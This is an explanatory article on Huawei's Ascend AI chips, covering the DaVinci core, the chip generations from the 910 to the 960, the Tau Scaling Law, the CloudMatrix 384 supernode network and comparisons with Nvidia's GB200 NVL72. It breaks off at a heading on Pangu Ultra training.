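# Huawei's 2012 Laboratories and the Ascend Clusters for Training Large Models

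## Huawei's central research and the Ascend chip

Ascend is a family of AI processors from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Customers use them for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, by running huge amounts of text or images through the model and correcting its errors. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Most of the arithmetic in both is matrix multiplication, and Huawei calls a processor built for it a neural processing unit, or NPU. One NPU is far too slow to train a large model, so Huawei joins hundreds or thousands of them into a single machine.

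US export controls limit what Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, may sell in China, and keep Huawei from using the most advanced chip factories. Ascend has become the leading Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips, and much of the argument about Chinese AI depends on how well it can replace them.

### The 2012 Laboratories and HiSilicon

Huawei founded the 2012 Laboratories, its central research organisation, in 2011 to do work further from the market than its product divisions do. The name comes from *2012*, a disaster film in which people build giant arks. According to SHINE's *Huawei flexes its muscles*, founder Ren Zhengfei explained the name by calling Huawei a Noah's Ark for the digital world. One of the laboratories, which studies AI models and algorithms, is called Noah's Ark Lab. Another is named after the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. The Central Software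 Institute, also part of the organisation, works on system software such as operating systems and compilers. KrASIA's *Huawei doubles down on AI research* (2025) reported that Huawei has since added a unit for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary older than the 2012 Laboratories, designs the Ascend chips. Huawei formally established it in 2004, according to Aaj TV's *Huawei's 'chip queen' etches her name in China's tech folklore*, a Reuters profile of He Tingbo, the engineer who runs Huawei's chip business. HiSilicon has no factories, so contract manufacturers, known as foundries, make its chips. Huawei's product divisions build servers around the chips, and Huawei Cloud rents out time on them.

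The reporting lines between these bodies are hard to establish. Zhang (2026), in *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore's Law in Chip Industry*, gives He's titles as president of the semiconductor business department and chair of the Huawei Scientist Committee. Neither title mentions HiSilicon or the 2012 Laboratories. Author affiliations are of limited help. *StrataCL* (2026), by Hu, Qin and colleagues, a paper on communication inside Ascend machines, lists nine of its authors only under "Huawei Technologies Company Ltd." In May 2026 state television showed a vice premier touring Huawei's research centre in Shanghai, and TrendForce's *Huawei's Chip Fundamental Technology Research Lab Featured on CCTV News Broadcast* (2026) treated the broadcast as the public debut of another laboratory. The laboratory's name does not show whether it belongs to the central research organisation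 or to the chip business.

The best evidence of a link is Liao Heng, who is chief scientist of both the 2012 Laboratories and HiSilicon, according to the biographical note in Liao and McColl's *Mathematics for Future Computing and Communications*, a 2022 collection. He leads teams working on computer architecture, processors and software platforms, and chairs a committee on fundamental theory. The book's title page lists only his HiSilicon affiliation.

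His publications cover nearly every layer of the system. The bibliography dblp credits him with papers on language-model design and automated theorem proving, and another, Heng Liao, with papers on the network that connects Ascend chips and on using it to serve models. Co-authorship shows that chip designers and AI researchers at Huawei work together, but not who sets the budget or approves a design.

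### The DaVinci core

DaVinci, the processor core inside every Ascend chip, is the clearest case of Liao's research reaching a product. He presented it at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers, in slides he wrote with three colleagues, *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019). The same four and three others wrote a later conference paper, *Ascend* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2021). The analysis firm TechInsights attributes the architecture to HiSilicon. By the 2019 talk, the design was already in chips ranging from the 8-watt Ascend 310, for cameras and other small devices, to the 350-watt Ascend 910, for training in data centres.

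DaVinci combines three kinds of arithmetic unit. A scalar unit handles one number at a time and a vector unit handles a row of them. The third, the "cube", multiplies two small square matrices. If each matrix has 16 rows and 16 columns, the product has 256 entries, and each entry is a sum of 16 products:

C<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i1</sub>B<sub>1j</sub> + A<sub>i2</sub>B<sub>2j</sub> + … + A<sub>i,16</sub>B<sub>16,j</sub>

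That makes 256 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications, each with an addition, from only 512 input numbers. The cube uses each input 16 times. This reuse is its advantage, because fetching a number from memory takes far more time and energy than multiplying it. Liao and colleagues report 8 trillion operations per second from 13.2 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 1.7 trillion from 5.2 square millimetres for a graphics processor with matrix units. By Huawei's own figures, that is about 1.9 times as much per square millimetre.

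A matrix multiplication passes through the core as follows.

1. The scalar unit reads the program, works out memory addresses and sends each instruction to one of three queues: cube, vector or memory transfer.
2. The memory transfer engine copies blocks of both matrices from outside the core into a 1-megabyte local buffer, L1.
3. The engine then moves smaller tiles from L1 into two 64-kilobyte buffers beside the cube, one for each matrix. It can transpose or rearrange the data on the way. A 16-by-16 tile of 16-bit numbers takes 512 bytes, so each buffer has room for 128 tiles.
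4. In every clock cycle the cube multiplies one pair of tiles and adds the result to running totals in a third buffer of 256 kilobytes.
5. The vector unit takes the finished totals and does what the cube cannot, such as applying the non-linear functions between a network's layers. The transfer engine writes the results back to memory.

The cube can multiply two 64-by-64 matrices in 64 cycles if the tiles arrive on time, since each matrix divides into 16 tiles and each output tile needs four tile products. The three queues run in parallel so that the transfer engine can fetch the next tiles while the cube works on the current ones. Nvidia's graphics processors hide much of the waiting by switching between many threads in hardware, whereas on a DaVinci core the programmer or the compiler must place data in the buffers and insert the signals that synchronize the queues. Liao and colleagues counted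 millions of valid ways to arrange one computation. CANN, Huawei's software layer for Ascend, is responsible for finding a good one.

A poor arrangement slows the chip greatly. In the slides' round figures, an engine performing 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second consumes data at 2,048 terabytes per second, while main memory supplies 1 terabyte per second. To keep the engine busy, the core must therefore use each number from main memory about 2,000 times before discarding it. A link to another chip in the same server supplies data at a twentieth of main memory's rate, and a link to another server at a hundredth.

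The chip's advertised speed follows from the size of the cube. The unit is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second; a teraFLOPS is 10<sup>12</sup> of them, a petaFLOPS 10<sup>15</sup> and an exaFLOPS 10<sup>18</sup>. By convention a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. The Ascend 910 has 32 cores, and at a clock rate of 1.0 gigahertz its peak is

32 cores × 4,096 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles per second = 262 teraFLOPS.

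Huawei advertised a peak of 256 teraFLOPS. The slides do not state the clock rate, but they list each of the 32 cores at 8 teraFLOPS, which gives 256. The difference of six teraFLOPS comes from rounding. The same slides multiply 256 teraFLOPS by 2,048 chips and get 512 petaFLOPS, which is correct only if a petaFLOPS is 1,024 teraFLOPS instead of 1,000. Reaching this kind of peak would require every cube to be busy in every cycle, which no real model achieves.

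Huawei later split the cube and the vector unit into separate cores, each with its own scalar unit, in its Atlas A2 and A3 products, the generation of the 910B and 910C. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x* explains that these cores exchange data through global memory. Separate cores can run independent programs, but the split is a disadvantage when a model alternates between matrix and vector work, as language models constantly do, because each handover sends data out to global memory and back. Huawei evidently saw the problem, since its *NPU Architecture Version 351x* describes another version of the core with direct paths between the cube's output buffer and the vector unit's buffer.

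### From the 910 to the 950

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chip is the finished package, which may contain several. The original 910 held eight parts: one compute die with the DaVinci cores, one die for input and output, four stacks of memory and two blank dies that only evened out the mechanical stress. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of dies stacked on top of one another and mounted right beside the processor.

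Peak speed also depends on the number format, so comparing the peak speeds of two chips in different formats is of little use. FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 in 16, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed and halves the memory a model needs, but reduces precision. BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than FP16 with fewer significant digits, which suits training. Formats with the prefix MX recover some of the lost precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. HiF8 is Huawei's own 8-bit format. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, described its precision as close to that of FP16.

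Most of the official figures for the newer chips come from the same speech, Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

| Chip | Year | Manufacturer | Compute dies | Peak, in teraFLOPS | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 2019 | TSMC | 1 | 256 (FP16) | 32 GB, 1.2 TB/s |
| 910B | about 2023 | SMIC; some dies from TSMC | 1 | about 390 (16-bit, estimate) | 64 GB, 1.6 TB/s (estimate) |
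| 910C | 2025 | SMIC; some dies from TSMC | 2 | about 781 (16-bit, implied) | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | 2026 | undisclosed | 2 | 486 (BF16), 1,000 (FP8), 2,000 (MXFP4) | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | 2026, planned for the fourth quarter | undisclosed | 2 | 547 (BF16), 1,000 (FP8), 2,000 (MXFP4) | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |

TSMC, based in Taiwan, is the industry's leading foundry, and SMIC is its largest Chinese competitor. The estimates for the 910B treat it as half a 910C. The two chips share a core version, but Huawei has sold the 910B in several grades, so a particular 910B may well be slower than estimated.

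The 910C's peak is also an inference. Xu said that a machine with 384 of these chips delivers up to 300 petaFLOPS, which works out at 781 teraFLOPS each. He didn't name a number format, but the figure is presumably for 16-bit numbers, since he presented FP8 as new with the 950. A peak of 781 teraFLOPS is at least physically plausible. Hu and colleagues describe two dies with 24 cores each, and if each core still has a cube unit that does 4,096 multiply-adds per cycle, that peak requires a clock of just under 2 gigahertz. But chips rated at 750 teraFLOPS would add up to 288 petaFLOPS, which Xu could easily have rounded to 300 in a keynote, so it is safer to read 781 as an upper estimate.

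With the 950, Huawei began selling two chips with the same compute silicon but different memory, because language models run in two stages with different needs. During "prefill", the model reads the whole prompt at once and uses each parameter it loads from memory for many words, so it needs arithmetic. During "decode", it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and must read its parameters again for each step, so it needs memory bandwidth. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has cheaper memory that runs at 1.6 terabytes per second, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. It can perform about 625 FP8 operations for each byte it reads, compared with about 250 for the 950DT, which is for decode and training. Huawei designed both kinds of memory itself, having previously bought its HBM.

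The 950 is a smaller advance for some work than its advertised 1 petaFLOPS suggests. In BF16, a common format for training, even the fastest 950DT has a lower peak than the 910C. Developers gain arithmetic speed only by moving the training run to 8-bit numbers, which takes care and does not suit every part of a model. Other improvements apply in any format. Xu announced 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth to other chips, 2.5 times the 910C's, and a minimum memory fetch of 128 bytes, down from 512, which helps when a program needs scattered pieces of data. Huawei's product page for its next large machine lists up to 1 exaFLOPS in FP8 from 1,024 of the 950DT chips, which agrees with 1 petaFLOPS per chip, though both figures are Huawei's.

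The planned Ascend 960 would double computing speed again, to 2 petaFLOPS in FP8, and have 288 gigabytes of memory. Xu scheduled it for late 2027, but Huawei has since moved the first version up to the first quarter of that year.

### The Tau Scaling Law and LogicFolding

Chipmakers have usually gained speed by shrinking transistors. US restrictions took away much of Huawei's ability to do this by cutting it off from TSMC and from the machines that print the finest patterns. Xu said in 2025 that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". In May 2026 He Tingbo presented an alternative, the Tau Scaling Law, at a circuits and systems conference in Shanghai.

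Engineers use the Greek letter τ (tau) for a time constant. When a transistor switches, the voltage at the far end of a wire rises gradually, and the delay is proportional to τ = RC, the wire's resistance times its capacitance. Both grow with the wire's length, so a wire half as long has roughly a quarter of the delay. The real saving is smaller because designers insert amplifiers into long wires. Smaller transistors made chips faster partly because they were closer together. He's proposal is to target the delay itself and reduce it wherever it occurs.

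Huawei (2026) lists four levels. In the device, engineers reduce the resistance and capacitance of transistors and their connections. In the circuit, they shorten the wires on the slowest paths. Across the chip, they design software and hardware together so that instructions and data wait less. In the complete system, they cut the time that messages take between chips, using Huawei's interconnect, UnifiedBus. As a "law" this is weaker than Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because Huawei gives no rate. It gives a list of things to optimise and a target for 2031, a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4-nanometre process. ActuIA's *Huawei announces LogicFolding 3D density without EUV machines* (2026) points out that the equivalence would come from stacking, without etching at that scale.

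The stacking technique is LogicFolding, Huawei's method at the circuit level. Designers divide a circuit between two stacked layers of transistors and join them with a grid of tiny metal contacts. A signal that used to cross the chip sideways can now take a short vertical path. According to He's speech, as reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines "τ Scaling" vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026), the contacts must be less than 2 micrometres apart and the layers aligned to within half a micrometre.

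Folding a square circuit into two layers halves its footprint and shortens each side by 29 per cent, which gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Huawei reports a reduction of about 30 per cent in the wiring that distributes the clock signal, close to that estimate. For its first folded processor, a Kirin smartphone chip, it claims 13 per cent more clock speed and 41 per cent better power efficiency in the fastest cores. Density rises from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. If Huawei counts by footprint, two full layers at the old density would have given 310 million, so the chip gets a little over half of the theoretical gain. Folding saves no silicon, since a factory has to process both layers, and this matters because Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity.

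G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights wrote of the speech, "In fact, there's little new here" (Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*). Hutcheson has a good case on the general principle. Engineers everywhere try to reduce RC delay, and two of He's device-level examples, strained silicon and high-k metal gates, have been standard in the industry since the 2000s. Commercial processors with memory stacked on logic also predate the speech by several years.

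The idea was not new inside Huawei either. Liao's 2019 slides included a plan for a phone processor with two stacked logic dies and another for a training chip with memory underneath the processor. A mass-produced chip that splits its fastest logic paths between layers at such a fine spacing would be new. An earlier summary, TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026), raised doubts about design software and heat, and He conceded that existing tools cannot lay out a folded circuit freely and that stacked layers are harder to cool. In an interview reported in The Star's *Huawei's top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face* (2026), Liao invited outsiders to judge once TechInsights and others had taken the phone chip apart.

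No Ascend chip on sale appears to use LogicFolding. Huawei said the Kirin chips planned for autumn 2026 would be the first to use it, and the 950PR had already reached customers in March 2026. The 950DT has the same compute silicon as the 950PR, so it cannot use LogicFolding either. Huawei says it has mass-produced 381 chips under the Tau Scaling Law since 2020, but this refers to the broad principle and is not evidence that folding works at scale.

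For AI chips, He described a further step called "System Folding". Doubling the side of a square die quadruples its arithmetic but only doubles the room for memory connections, because arithmetic grows with the die's area and the connections grow with the length of its edges. Placing memory, power supply and optical links on the face of the die would let them grow with its area too. Silicon Semiconductor reports a forecast of more than a hundredfold gain in hardware density by 2035, but the proposal is not tied to any Ascend product. Ascend customers can currently buy only the system-level part of the Tau programme, which is in the connections between chips.

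## How hundreds of chips are joined into one machine

### Why training needs fast links

A large model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters. Training usually mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Those bytes hold the parameter, its gradient (the correction calculated from the latest batch of text) and the averages that the training algorithm keeps from earlier batches. The total is 10.7 terabytes, enough to fill 84 Ascend 910C chips before they store any intermediate results. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which must exchange partial results throughout the run.

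How often chips exchange data depends on how the work is split among them. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026) orders the common methods from the most frequent exchange to the least. With tensor parallelism, a small group of chips shares each matrix multiplication and combines results many times in every layer. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each chip holds a few of the "experts", and the chips send each token to the right experts and back. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, so the group only has to pass on the output of its last layer. With data parallelism, each group trains a copy of the model on different text, and the groups average their gradients once per training step. Data parallelism therefore works over a fairly slow network, which would not be fast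 enough for tensor parallelism.

In an ordinary cluster, the eight or so chips in a server have fast links to each other but a much slower network to everything else. Many operators therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism inside one server, according to Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) reports that traffic leaving the server also has to wait for a CPU to manage the transfer. In a speech reported by 李 (2026) in *以灵衢互联为核心，打造集群与超节点协同的新计算架构*, the Huawei executive Yang Chaobin said that clusters of 100,000 chips get useful model arithmetic from only about 20 per cent of their capacity. Yang was launching Huawei's alternative at the time, so the figure needs some caution.

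A supernode is a group of many servers on one fast internal network. The fast links still stop at the edge of the supernode, but they connect far more chips than the links inside a single server.

### Two machines called Atlas 900

Huawei has used the name Atlas 900 for both designs. The first, from 2019, was an ordinary cluster of thousands of Ascend 910 chips. Huawei said at the launch that the cluster had trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, in 59.8 seconds. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and fits easily on one chip, so data parallelism was enough and the slow links between servers mattered little. Liao's slides from that year show bandwidth falling fivefold when data leaves a server.

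The second is the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD of 2025, a supernode of up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. CloudMatrix 384 is the Huawei Cloud service that runs on it, and most published measurements come from that service. In an interview transcribed in *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), Eric Xu now says that Huawei released both a supernode and a cluster in 2019. But the 2019 Atlas 900 was a cluster in the usual sense, because bandwidth dropped so steeply between its servers.

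### Inside CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks. Twelve hold four servers each, and the other four contain only switches. Each server has eight Ascend 910C chips, four Kunpeng CPUs (Huawei's general-purpose processors) and seven switch chips, for a total of 384 Ascend chips and 192 CPUs across the machine.

Zuo and colleagues describe three separate networks:

- The UnifiedBus network links every Ascend chip and every CPU in the supernode. It carries the heavy traffic of tensor and expert parallelism, and all access to shared memory.
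- A second network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) over Ethernet, a standard way to copy data between machines without involving their CPUs. It connects the Ascend chips to other supernodes. In serving, it also carries stored results from the chips that read prompts to the chips that write answers.
- An ordinary data-centre network handles management, storage and traffic with users. Each server reaches it through one network card.

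Unlike a conventional network, UnifiedBus lets an Ascend chip read or write another chip's memory by address, much as it uses its own, without waiting for the other chip to answer a message. The same mechanism combines the CPUs' main memory into a shared pool. When the cluster serves a model, the pool holds the model's parameters and its KV cache, the intermediate results for text the model has already read. Any chip can fetch a user's cache at about the same speed, so the scheduler can send the user's next request to any idle chip. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* proposes using the pool in training too, for data that does not fit in the chips' own memory.

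A small piece of data shows how the switches work together. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of the same model, one token travels between layers as 7,168 numbers of 16 bits, about 14 kilobytes. To send it to a chip in another rack:

1. A vector core on the sending die writes the numbers to an address that stands for memory on the distant chip.
2. The data leaves through the die's UnifiedBus transceivers. There are seven of them, matching the seven switches on the server's board.
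3. Each board switch has 16 links to the switch racks, one to every switch in its own group. There are seven such groups.
4. The upper switch has 48 ports, one for each server in the supernode, so it can pass the data straight down to the right one.
5. A board switch there delivers the numbers to the receiving die's memory.

Between servers, Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 2.1 microseconds and a one-way bandwidth of 150 gigabytes per second. Inside a server, where data crosses one switch instead of three, the delay was 0.7 microseconds and the bandwidth was 170 gigabytes per second. Between the two dies of one chip, the delay was 0.2 microseconds and the bandwidth was 210 gigabytes per second.

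At 150 gigabytes per second, a token's 14 kilobytes take only 0.1 microseconds to transmit, so nearly all of the 2.2 microseconds it takes to travel between servers is delay. The trip takes almost three times as long as it would within one server. A batch of 2,000 tokens takes about 193 microseconds between servers and 169 within one, a difference of 14 per cent, so distance inside the supernode matters much less for large messages than for small ones.

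Zuo and colleagues report that less than 3 per cent of bandwidth is lost between servers, with less than 1 microsecond of added delay. Hu and colleagues' figures imply a 12 per cent loss and 1.4 microseconds of added delay. The two groups may have used different software or message sizes. Both bandwidth losses are small compared with the fivefold drop of 2019.

Published bandwidths for this link range from 150 to 800 gigabytes per second, mostly because people count different things. Xu's comparison of the 910C with the Ascend 950 lists the 910C at 800 gigabytes per second. The other figures are consistent with this if 800 is the total for a whole chip in both directions. *ASAP*, a Huawei paper on serving (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), appears to count each die as a device.

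| Bandwidth, GB/s | Unit | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | chip | both ways | implied by Xu |
| nearly 400 | chip (inferred) | one way (inferred) | Hu and colleagues |
| 400 | die (inferred) | both ways | Chen and colleagues |
| 150 to 170, measured | die (inferred) | one way | Hu and colleagues |

On this reading a die can send at most 200 gigabytes per second, and programs reach 75 to 85 per cent of that.

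### Serving and communication in practice

Zuo and colleagues tested the machine by serving DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same 671 billion parameters, in an 8-bit integer format (INT8). They used 256 of the 384 chips, with 96 processing prompts (prefill) and 160 generating answers (decode). Prompts were 4,096 tokens long.

In prefill, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second. The abstract's figure of 6,688 is a projection for a perfectly even load across the experts. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second while every user received a new token within 50 milliseconds. This result assumes that the model correctly predicts an extra token 70 per cent of the time. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, the rate fell to 538 tokens per second. The 8-bit version scored no more than 0.8 points below DeepSeek's own service on any of the 16 benchmarks.

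The paper also compares these rates with published results for two older Nvidia chips. The H100 decoded 2,172 tokens per second and the H800, a version for the Chinese market, 2,325, both with larger batches. Per chip, Nvidia was 12 to 20 per cent ahead. The paper claims the lead for Huawei in tokens per second per teraFLOPS, with 1.29 against 1.10 and 1.17. This measure favours the 910C in decode, where memory bandwidth is often the limit, because the chip has nearly as much bandwidth as the Nvidia chips but about a quarter less 8-bit arithmetic. Per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, the 910C comes last, with about 607 tokens per second against 648 and 694. The prefill comparison is fairer because arithmetic is the main limit. With default settings, Huawei's system gets 3.76 tokens per second from each teraFLOPS and the H100 system 3.18.

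A minor test in the same paper gives better evidence of the network's speed. Engineers often split a batch in two so that one half computes while the other communicates. The developers of SGLang, a serving program, had reported a 35 per cent gain from this on Nvidia clusters, but the gain on CloudMatrix 384 was only 6 to 9 per cent in decode. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to faster communication, which leaves less waiting time to fill with computation.

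Fast links do not shorten the time chips spend waiting for slower chips to finish computing. Chen and colleagues found that prompts on Huawei Cloud ranged from 31 tokens to about 100,000, and the time for one part of the calculation, attention, grows with the square of the prompt's length. All groups of chips had to synchronise before and after every expert layer, so faster groups waited for slower ones. For prompts under 512 tokens, this waiting took up 55 per cent of the time to the first token of the answer. ASAP lets each chip leave its results in a buffer in another chip's memory and continue working. In a test that excluded prompts above 32,000 tokens, it handled 20 requests per second within a 5-second limit on the time to first token, compared with 10.5 for the best conventional method.

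Hu and colleagues found more waste in the software that moves the data. Huawei's standard communication library copies data into its own buffer, sends it, and copies it out at the other end. In a training run on 512 dies, this traffic slowed the calculations running alongside it by 25 per cent. A version without the extra copies reduced the slowdown to 13 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent of the link's peak also occupied 24 of the 48 vector cores on each die.

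The replacement library, StrataCL, makes memory accessible to other chips as soon as a program reserves it, which removes the need for copies. It also moves large transfers to a separate copying engine, which frees the vector cores. Group operations, in which many chips combine or share data, ran up to 1.6 times as fast, and training steps for a language model ran up to 1.4 times as fast. Faster transfers alone cannot explain the second gain. By the paper's estimate, communication takes 30 to 45 per cent of training time, and making 45 per cent of the work 1.6 times as fast makes the whole only 1.2 times as fast. Much of the rest probably comes from freeing cores and memory that had been used for communication. The paper appeared a year after the machine, so early customers probably got much less performance than the hardware could deliver.

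### The comparison with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

Nvidia's closest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips in one rack with copper cables. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published the best-known comparison in April 2025, and the power figures are its estimates.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak in BF16, petaFLOPS | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
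| High-bandwidth memory, TB | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power, kW | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| TeraFLOPS per watt | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 |

By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's machine needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same compute, since it draws 3.9 times the power and does 1.7 times the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis's headline ratio is 2.6, which would follow if the Nvidia rack drew about 129 kilowatts instead of 145. Zuo and colleagues' results per teraFLOPS imply that each Huawei chip performs about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second. If the 16-bit rate is half of that, Huawei's machine delivers 288 petaFLOPS, matching the lower estimate, and the power ratio rises to 2.4.

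Huawei's power disadvantage depends on what a customer needs. By the same figures, Huawei uses 1.8 times as much power as Nvidia per unit of memory bandwidth but only 1.1 times as much per terabyte of memory. Comparing the systems in BF16 favours Huawei, because Nvidia's chips can also calculate in 4-bit numbers, while the 910C goes no lower than 8 bits. The NVL72 peaks at 720 petaFLOPS in 4-bit numbers and Huawei's system at about 580 in 8-bit numbers, so Huawei's lead in total arithmetic disappears for models that tolerate 4-bit numbers.

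According to 母, Xu said that an NVL72 chip has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth inside its rack but only 0.2 outside it, while UnifiedBus provides up to 0.8 between racks. By these figures, an Nvidia chip has more than twice the bandwidth of a 910C inside the rack, but Huawei is ahead for groups of 73 to 384 chips. Beyond 384, CloudMatrix also relies on a slower RDMA network.

Huawei argues that scale makes up for weaker chips. Xu concedes that Chinese manufacturing limits the individual chip, but claims that Huawei leads the world in joining many of them. The table supports him on totals, and a large mixture-of-experts model benefits from having so much memory on one fast network. China can also supply the electricity for these clusters more easily than it can supply advanced chips.

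The scale can also be seen as a weakness, because it requires more power and optical parts and leads to more failures. Copper cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so the machine needs optical modules to convert them to light. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 of these modules, whereas the NVL72 needs none for the links among its 72 chips. Assuming a module lasts a million hours on average, one of the 6,912 would fail about every six days. Customers who cannot buy Nvidia's machine may accept the extra power use, but the most serious drawback is probably the number of dies. Matching one NVL72 in BF16 takes about 230 Ascend chips, or 460 compute dies, and advanced dies are what Huawei finds hardest to get.

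### The Atlas 950 and the Atlas 960E

Huawei's next supernodes are much larger. The peaks below for the Atlas 950 and Atlas 960 are Huawei's figure for one chip multiplied by the number of chips.

| Supernode | Chips | Peak in FP8, exaFLOPS | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | 384 of the 910C | no FP8; about 0.3 in 16-bit | in use |
| Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 of the 950DT | about 8 | in testing, with some commercial use reported |
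| Atlas 960E | up to 4,096 of the 960 | 8 | announced |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 of the 960 | about 31 | announced in 2025 |

Connecting more servers requires switches with more ports. In CloudMatrix 384, each upper switch needs a port for every server, so its 48 ports limit the system to 48 servers. Yang announced a switch for links between racks that has 176 ports, each running at 1.6 terabits per second. Liao argues that the processors need more ports as well, because the number of chips within reach of a single switch grows with the number of ports on both the processors and the switches.

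Liao's paper describes a supernode of more than 8,000 nodes that can all synchronise in under 10 microseconds. It also gives a total memory bandwidth of 6.7 petabytes per second, but 8,192 950DT chips at 4 terabytes per second each would have about 33 petabytes per second. Liao may be counting something else, such as memory access over the network.

RCR Wireless' *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event* reported in 2025 that the Atlas 950 was due in the last quarter of 2026. Accounts of its progress differ. On 17 September 2026, TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* reported that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) reported that Xu told journalists the same day that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing and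 that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Both accounts can be true if a few customers have early machines, or machines with the 950PR. Xu's account is more specific and less flattering to Huawei.

Xu also said that Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Xu describes it as a cluster of supernodes, while Liao calls it one computer. It has about half as many chips as the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which has over 500,000 according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025).

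The Atlas 960E, which Huawei announced in September 2026, moves the optics closer to the chip. In older machines, the signal travels through about a metre of copper before an optical module converts it to light. With near-packaged optics, the converter sits beside the chip package, and the signal crosses only about five centimetres of copper. Liao estimates that this cuts signal loss by 9 to 11 decibels, from more than 20, so roughly ten times as much of the signal's power survives. The alternative, co-packaged optics, puts the converter inside the package and would cut the loss by about 3 decibels more, roughly doubling the surviving power. Xu prefers near-packaged optics because they cost almost 40 per cent less and because a broken converter does not ruin the AI chip next to it.

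Huawei says in a press release, carried by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), that 5,500 of the new converters replace 48,000 conventional modules. TechNode gives 40,000. The higher number fits better, since each converter carries 7.2 terabits per second, as much as nine of the 800-gigabit modules. Huawei puts the power saving at over 550 kilowatts, about as much as SemiAnalysis estimates an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses, and availability at 99.8 per cent, which would mean some 17 hours of downtime a year. Both figures are forecasts for a machine whose chip is due in the first quarter of 2027. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* reports that even an earlier, slower converter, at 3.2 terabits per second, was not due for live use until late 2026.

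The Atlas 960E has about a quarter as many chips as the Atlas 960, which Huawei promised in 2025 for late 2027. Its peak FP8 performance is no higher than the Atlas 950's, but it reaches that level with half as many chips. Huawei does not seem to have dropped the larger Atlas 960. On the day of the announcement, *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) still described an Ascend 960 system with 15,488 chips in 220 racks, covering about 2,200 square metres.

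## Training large models on Ascend: software, methods and results

### From PyTorch to the chip

A training step on Ascend starts as ordinary Python code. Developers describe the model in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, or in MindSpore, Huawei's own. The framework runs a batch of text forward through the model, works backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjusts the parameters. These operations pass through the layers of CANN to reach the chip. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes these layers.

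1. An extension called torch_npu matches the operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with a small program for the chip, known as a kernel.
2. CANN supplies the kernel from its operator library, and its runtime on the server's CPU sends the kernel to the chip.
3. The kernel moves its data into the buffers of the DaVinci core and calculates there.
4. When chips need each other's results, HCCL, the communication library in CANN, exchanges them. Nvidia's counterpart is NCCL.

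If the library has no kernel for a new kind of layer, PyTorch assembles the layer from many small kernels, which is slow. Developers can instead write a new kernel in AscendC, Huawei's kernel language, but that takes specialist work. MindSpore can compile the whole model into a graph before running it, so the compiler can determine the execution plan in advance.

Another layer of software divides the model among chips. For its Pangu large models, Huawei used its MindSpeed library with Megatron, an open-source framework from Nvidia.

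### Pangu Ultra: a dense model on 8,192 NPUs

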